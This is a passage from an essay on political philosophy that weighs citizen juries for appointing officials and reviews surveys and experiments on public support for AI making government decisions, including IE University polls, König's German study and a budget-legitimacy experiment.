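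If at least 95% of people turn down the invitation, a lottery gives them an equal chance of being invited more than an equal chance of governing. The chance of serving is also tiny. A country with 50 million adults that held ten assemblies of 100 people every year would fill 60,000 seats in 60 years, or about one for every 800 adults. Almost everyone would remain one of Lafont's outsiders for life. An ordinary citizen's chance of entering parliament is even smaller, so these odds are a stronger objection to replacing voting with assemblies than to using assemblies at all.

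### Juries that appoint officials

Assembly members usually discuss policy, but citizens could also appoint officials. In *Twee hervormingen voor een rechtvaardigere overheid*, the economist Paul Frijters (2023) proposes that juries of randomly chosen citizens fill the top posts in ministries, courts, universities, large hospitals and other bodies that depend on public money. Each jury would make one appointment, so a country would need hundreds of juries a year.

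His example is the head of the Dutch public broadcaster. Twenty people drawn by lot from the population register would get paid time off, a budget and a deadline. Politicians and civil servants would fix the salary and the legal duties beforehand, but they could not supply a shortlist or experts. The jurors would decide what they wanted from the broadcaster, look for candidates and interview them if they wished. If they did not all agree, a majority could decide. They would then publish a report giving their reasons and accounting for their spending.

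Frijters points out that jurors would judge people, as voters already do, and would not have to work out a whole field of policy. Each member of a 20-person jury would also have good reason to pay attention, because they would have a great deal of influence on the result, while a voter in a national election has almost none. He also cites Venice, which for centuries used lotteries to help choose its leaders, though only among the upper class.

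Frijters's proposal leaves the judgement to citizens chosen by chance, so it hardly needs an algorithm. In the comments on *Citizen-jury appointments?* (2021), the blog post where he first asked readers to find flaws in his plan, he says he is uneasy even about quotas, because somebody has to administer them. Dissident Voice's *Let Juries Choose Public Officials* makes a similar proposal but calls for each jury to be a representative cross-section of the public, which is hard to achieve with 20 people. If a fifth of adults live in the countryside, about 1 in 90 juries drawn at random will have no rural member.

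A small jury can also disagree with the public by chance. Suppose that 60% of adults would prefer B to A as city auditor if they had studied both candidates. A random jury of 20 would have a majority for A about 13% of the time and split evenly about 12% of the time. This is much better than letting one random ballot decide, which would appoint A 40% of the time. With 100 jurors, the chance of a majority for A would fall to about 2%, but the jury would cost more and discussion would be harder.

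It is harder to know whether the jurors would recognise a good auditor. One reader of the blog post asked how 20 random people would find the right head of a statistics bureau, and whether they would have to search the internet. Frijters expects candidates to come forward because these are top jobs, and would leave the jurors to find their own outside advice. He admits that appointees might know less about their field than insiders, but thinks they would bring a fresh view. That trade may be good at a broadcaster, but it is worse for an auditor, who has to notice false invoices from the first week. Frijters also mentions having a more expert jury draw up a list for an ordinary jury to pick from. This would help, but the first jury could then settle much of the result, as the screening program did when it kept C off the ballot.

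**Capture.** Each jury would be a poor target for bribery, because it would meet once, fill a single post and keep its membership secret until it had decided. Frijters also wants few rules and no facilitators, because a rich company might influence anyone who helps the jury. But if a jury interviews five candidates, those five will see who its members are. Somebody also has to run the draw, and one reader recalled that the Medici gained power over Florence by controlling which names went into the bags. In the discussion under *Appointing public officials by sortition*, a critic warned that insiders could wait until the jury had finished, then move the real power to a deputy or cut the organisation's budget. Frijters replies that this would be difficult to hide, because heads usually sign the cheques and appoint the people below them. Politicians could more easily weaken the job in advance,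 since they would still write its description.

The jury would explain its choice in writing, which many ministers never do, but it would not be held accountable for the result. If the auditor turned out to be a fraud, the 20 jurors would already have disbanded, whereas a mayor who had appointed her might lose the next election. *Would sortition help against corruption?* (2016), an earlier post on the same blog, similarly argues that randomly selected members of parliament would have less reason to behave well than politicians whose party has a reputation to protect. Jurors making one modest decision would have fewer opportunities to profit from it, but they would also have no reputation at stake.

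Terry Bouricius, a former American legislator who joined the discussion, proposed that new juries regularly review each official and dismiss poor performers. Another jury would fill the vacancy, because a jury that could both dismiss and appoint might remove a good official to install its favourite. The city could then remove a bad auditor without waiting five years. The mayor would still answer for the auditor's budget, but nobody would answer to voters for choosing the auditor.

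## Surveys and experiments on whether citizens want machines to decide

The objection that automated choice frustrates citizens' preferences depends partly on whether citizens want people to make public decisions. If most of them would happily leave those decisions to a machine, insisting that people decide would frustrate more preferences than it satisfied. Two European surveys seemed to find that a quarter of the public, and later half, was ready for this, but support is much lower when researchers ask more precisely what the machine should do.

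### From 25% to 51%

In January 2019, IE University in Madrid surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries through an online panel run by SurveyMonkey. It asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". The university's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour, with support ranging from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. However, the eight national figures average 29%, with or without weighting by population, and the university does not explain the difference.

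In January 2021 the university instead asked 2,769 adults in 11 countries, including China and the United States, how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm" that would use their data to maximise their interests. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) puts support at 51% in Europe, 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the United Kingdom. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most of those over 55 did not. The press release, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, went further than the survey's proposal, which would have left some human members in parliament.

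The two figures do not establish that support for AI in government doubled in two years, because the survey questions differed. In 2019 people judged a machine that would make important decisions. In 2021 they had to accept or reject a single proposal that combined a smaller parliament, an algorithm in the empty seats and a promise that it would serve their interests. The university had also switched to panels from another company, Netquest, dropped Ireland and Portugal, and added Estonia, Poland and Sweden. Even in the six countries that took part both times, the figures changed very unevenly.

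| Country | In favour, 2019 question | In favour, 2021 question |
|---|---|---|
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

With roughly 250 to 320 people per country, chance could easily move a national figure by 5 or 6 points, but not by the 40 points seen in Spain. The new wording probably appealed to people in some countries more than in others. If Europeans in general had grown fonder of AI, support should have risen in Britain and the Netherlands too. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters had approved cutting their parliament from 945 seats to 600. Many of the Italians who answered the survey four months later therefore already liked part of the proposal.

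König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, also objects that people may have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament. If 40 people in 100 want fewer parliamentarians, regardless of who or what gets the seats, and 15 of the other 60 like the algorithm, the proposal gets 55% support, even though the algorithm itself may have won over only 15 people.

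The published results also include no "don't know" answers to this question. In the same survey, 41% of Europeans chose "I don't know" when asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China. Algorithms in parliament are a less familiar subject, so some of the 51% may have had no real opinion.

### Advice, decisions and office

König's own survey separates uses of AI that the two earlier questions ran together. He asked 1,115 Germans, from an online panel representative of adults up to 74, to rate six uses on a scale from 1 to 5. In order of increasing power, the AI would:

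1. perform routine administrative tasks;
2. perform complex administrative tasks;
3. help to prepare political decisions, for instance in ministries;
4. assist members of parliament with their decisions;
5. take decisions that politicians would otherwise take;
6. compete in elections.

Only the first use scored above the middle of the scale on average. The last two scored very low, and only about 10% of respondents gave them a 3 or more. This is far below the 31% and 46% of Germans who supported the proposals in IE University's surveys. Support was lower even though König had first described real cases in which AI assists or replaces professionals, and asked respondents to keep in mind that the technology would improve.

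The answers fell into three pairs, which König calls administration, assisting political decisions and replacing politicians. Germans therefore distinguish clearly between a machine that advises a politician and one that replaces the politician. They distinguish much less between an AI that makes politicians' decisions, which it may do without anyone's vote, and an AI that runs in an election it can lose, though this difference matters to the argument about preferences. Most respondents disliked both, which is consistent with the small vote most AI candidates have received.

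People who were generally optimistic about AI were much more willing to let it do administrative work or advise politicians. Optimism was less than half as strongly linked to support for replacing politicians, which, unlike support for the other two uses, also varied with people's idea of democracy. Those who valued a variety of opinions and the chance to keep contesting decisions were more opposed, as were those with a populist view, who think politics should carry out the people's one true will. Support was higher among people who think politics should deliver whatever citizens currently want, and among those content to leave politics to the professionals.

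König expected supporters of rule by experts to welcome AI too, since writers such as Sætra treat government by AI as a kind of technocracy. He found no clear link, and suggests that these people have human experts in mind. His explanations warrant some caution, because all the factors he measured together account for only 16% of the variation in attitudes to replacing politicians, compared with 41% for administration.

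None of these questions covers software that chooses a human official who then governs, which is the central case for this subject. A citizen who would never accept software as city auditor might accept software that picked the auditor from a list of qualified accountants. Or she might care more about losing her vote than about whether a person or software does the audits. König's results suggest that she would accept a ranked shortlist more readily than a binding choice, but he did not ask about choosing officials.

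### The same budget from three different hands

Surveys measure what people think of an arrangement in the abstract, while an experiment can test whether people judge a decision differently when only the decision-maker changes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes one such experiment that Starke and Lünich published in 2020. They recruited volunteers from a German research panel in April 2019 and kept 572 after removing people who had rushed or failed an attention check.

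All participants read about 250 words on the European Union's annual budget and saw the same pie chart of how the EU divides the money. Only the last paragraph of the text differed. In it, 182 people read that EU politicians decided on the budget, 186 that an AI system would propose it and politicians would pass it, and 204 that the AI system would decide alone. The text said the AI would use all available data to deliver the best results, but not what it would aim for. Participants then rated the process and its outcome on five-point scales.

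| What participants rated | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' opportunity to influence the decision | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Whether the process would achieve the budget's goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Acceptance of the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

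Each column compares one arrangement with a decision by politicians alone. When politicians still had to pass the budget, people thought citizens had less influence but otherwise judged the arrangement about as legitimate as the present system. When AI decided alone, people rated it lower on every measure. Starke and Lünich had expected people to rate its results higher, because earlier research had found people fairly confident in the quality of automated decisions.

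People accepted the same budget less readily when a machine had set it. They may care who decides, regardless of what the decision is, which would support the complaint that even a perfect machine frustrates citizens' wish to govern themselves. But participants also thought the AI was less likely to achieve the budget's goals, so they may have doubted its competence. If so, they might accept a machine with a good record. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because participants were not told that the machine's budgets had worked.

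The sample limits how far the findings apply, since all the participants came from a German volunteer panel and 59% had a university-level education. Some may also have misunderstood or disbelieved the text they read. Those who read that AI decided alone rated the role of politicians at 2.63 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, well above the minimum. If they assumed that politicians were still involved, the experiment probably underestimates how much people dislike decisions by AI alone.

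### Benefits without control

A later experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), examines people's sense of control directly. People felt less in control in every area of government it covered, even when it presented AI as a narrow tool with tangible benefits. The researchers conclude that AI can strengthen trust, one foundation of democratic legitimacy, while weakening another, people's feeling that they have some control.

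A government that measured only people's satisfaction with its services would miss their feeling of lost control. But that feeling is weak evidence that they have actually lost control. A citizen whose tax office replaces a clerk with a program may feel less in control, although she never had any say over the clerk.

In October 2025, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* asked 3,010 adults in ten countries whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss. The AI boss resembles the philosophers' perfect machine, but 90.3% chose the human and 9.7% the AI. Even in the most receptive country, only 16% chose the AI. If people judged bosses purely by their results, as an instrumentalist judges governments, they should have chosen the AI.

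But people's views about bosses may not apply to politicians. People may want a boss who notices when they are ill, or may not believe that a flawless AI could exist, even when asked to assume one. The result also doesn't show that enthusiasm has faded since 2021, because the 2025 survey had no question about AI in parliament.

AI can also help make human decisions more acceptable. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their personal experiences of a policy issue. An interactive display then shows those experiences beside predictions of how much support a policy has. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display made participants more likely to see the process as legitimate and increased their trust and their understanding of people who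 disagreed.

This is encouraging for the use of AI as an adviser, since elections need losers to accept the result. But the experiment measured only perceived legitimacy, and a display that helps the losing side accept a fair decision might also help it accept an unfair one, for instance if the organisers had kept some residents out of the vote.

### Trust in machines or distrust of politicians?

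IE University attributed the results of both its early surveys to people's low opinion of politics. In 2019 Diego Rubio, director of the centre that ran the survey, said in IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* that the results probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Two years later his colleague Oscar Jonsson described a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). This explanation is plausible, but neither man reported testing it. The 2019 question did not mention politicians, although the press release put them in its title.

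Other answers in the 2021 survey offer some indirect evidence that part of the attraction was having fewer parliamentarians. People who trusted an algorithm to make laws would presumably trust it with a visa application too. But only about a third of Europeans preferred AI to a civil servant for deciding on their visa or welfare payments, and a quarter preferred it for granting a mortgage. In Spain, 66% would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but only 37% would let AI approve a visa. In Britain the figures were much closer, at 31% and 24%.

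The comparison is imperfect because respondents had to choose between a human and AI in the visa question, but only had to say whether they were for or against a proposal in the other. People may also take more care over a decision about their own visa than over a few seats in a distant parliament.

König tested the explanation more directly and found little evidence for it. He measured how satisfied Germans were with how democracy works, how much they trusted institutions such as parliament and the courts, and whether they felt that politicians failed to represent them. People who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to let AI replace politicians. Low trust in institutions was similarly linked to this willingness, but only when he left out the other two measures. Feeling badly represented had no clear link to it. The budget experiment fits this pattern. Participants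 gave EU politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens influence the decision, but scored AI even lower.

These findings are compatible if distrust makes people want fewer politicians without making them want machines. IE University's 2021 question combined fewer politicians with an algorithm, while König asked about AI taking politicians' decisions without offering a smaller parliament. Researchers could test this by giving random groups versions of the 2021 question that assign the empty seats to an algorithm, independent experts, citizens drawn by lot, or nobody. If every version got about 50% support, the algorithm would have added nothing to the appeal of having fewer politicians.

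The answer would also affect how long any support might last. A Spaniard who prefers an algorithm because she thinks her representatives are corrupt has a real preference, but it could change if her representatives did. When the 2021 survey asked Europeans what would most improve their belief in democracy, ending corruption came first among five options. If honest candidates ran, she might want to vote for them, but she could only do so if her country had kept a way to take the seats back from the algorithm.

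### What a majority cannot settle

If IE University's figure for Spain were completely reliable, and two-thirds of Spaniards wanted to give seats to an algorithm, that alone would not oblige the other third to obey laws passed with the algorithm's votes. As the imaginary referendum showed, even a fair vote may not bind the losers if they have no way to reverse it. A survey has less authority than a vote, because nobody campaigns beforehand, no one has settled the terms of the scheme, and a few hundred people answer on behalf of millions who did not appoint them.

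A national average can also hide differences between the people who would run the machines and those subject to their decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 survey across 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI making decisions, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. If a majority supported automating welfare decisions, but consisted mainly of people who would never claim welfare, claimants could reasonably question whether that majority should decide.

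Evidence of public opposition also has limits. If most Germans reject AI politicians, a government that imposed them now would frustrate its citizens and act without their authorisation. That supports the first claim in premise 7, that citizens have not authorised an algorithm, but not the second, that they cannot. Many respondents may object because they think today's systems are unreliable or badly regulated. In a Portuguese study that the same review cites, transparency and strong regulation were the most important conditions for trusting AI in public administration. Such objections could disappear after ten years of good results, but a practice that is wrong in principle would still be wrong if 90% of citizens came to like it.

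People can also dislike letting a machine decide even when doing so is defensible. Poland's justice ministry introduced software that assigns court cases to judges at random. If it works as intended, no official can pick a friendly judge. A survey might find that most Poles would rather have a person assign the cases, perhaps because random assignment sounds careless. The ministry would then have good reason to explain the system or reconsider it, but the survey would not show that a defendant whose judge was drawn at random had been wronged.
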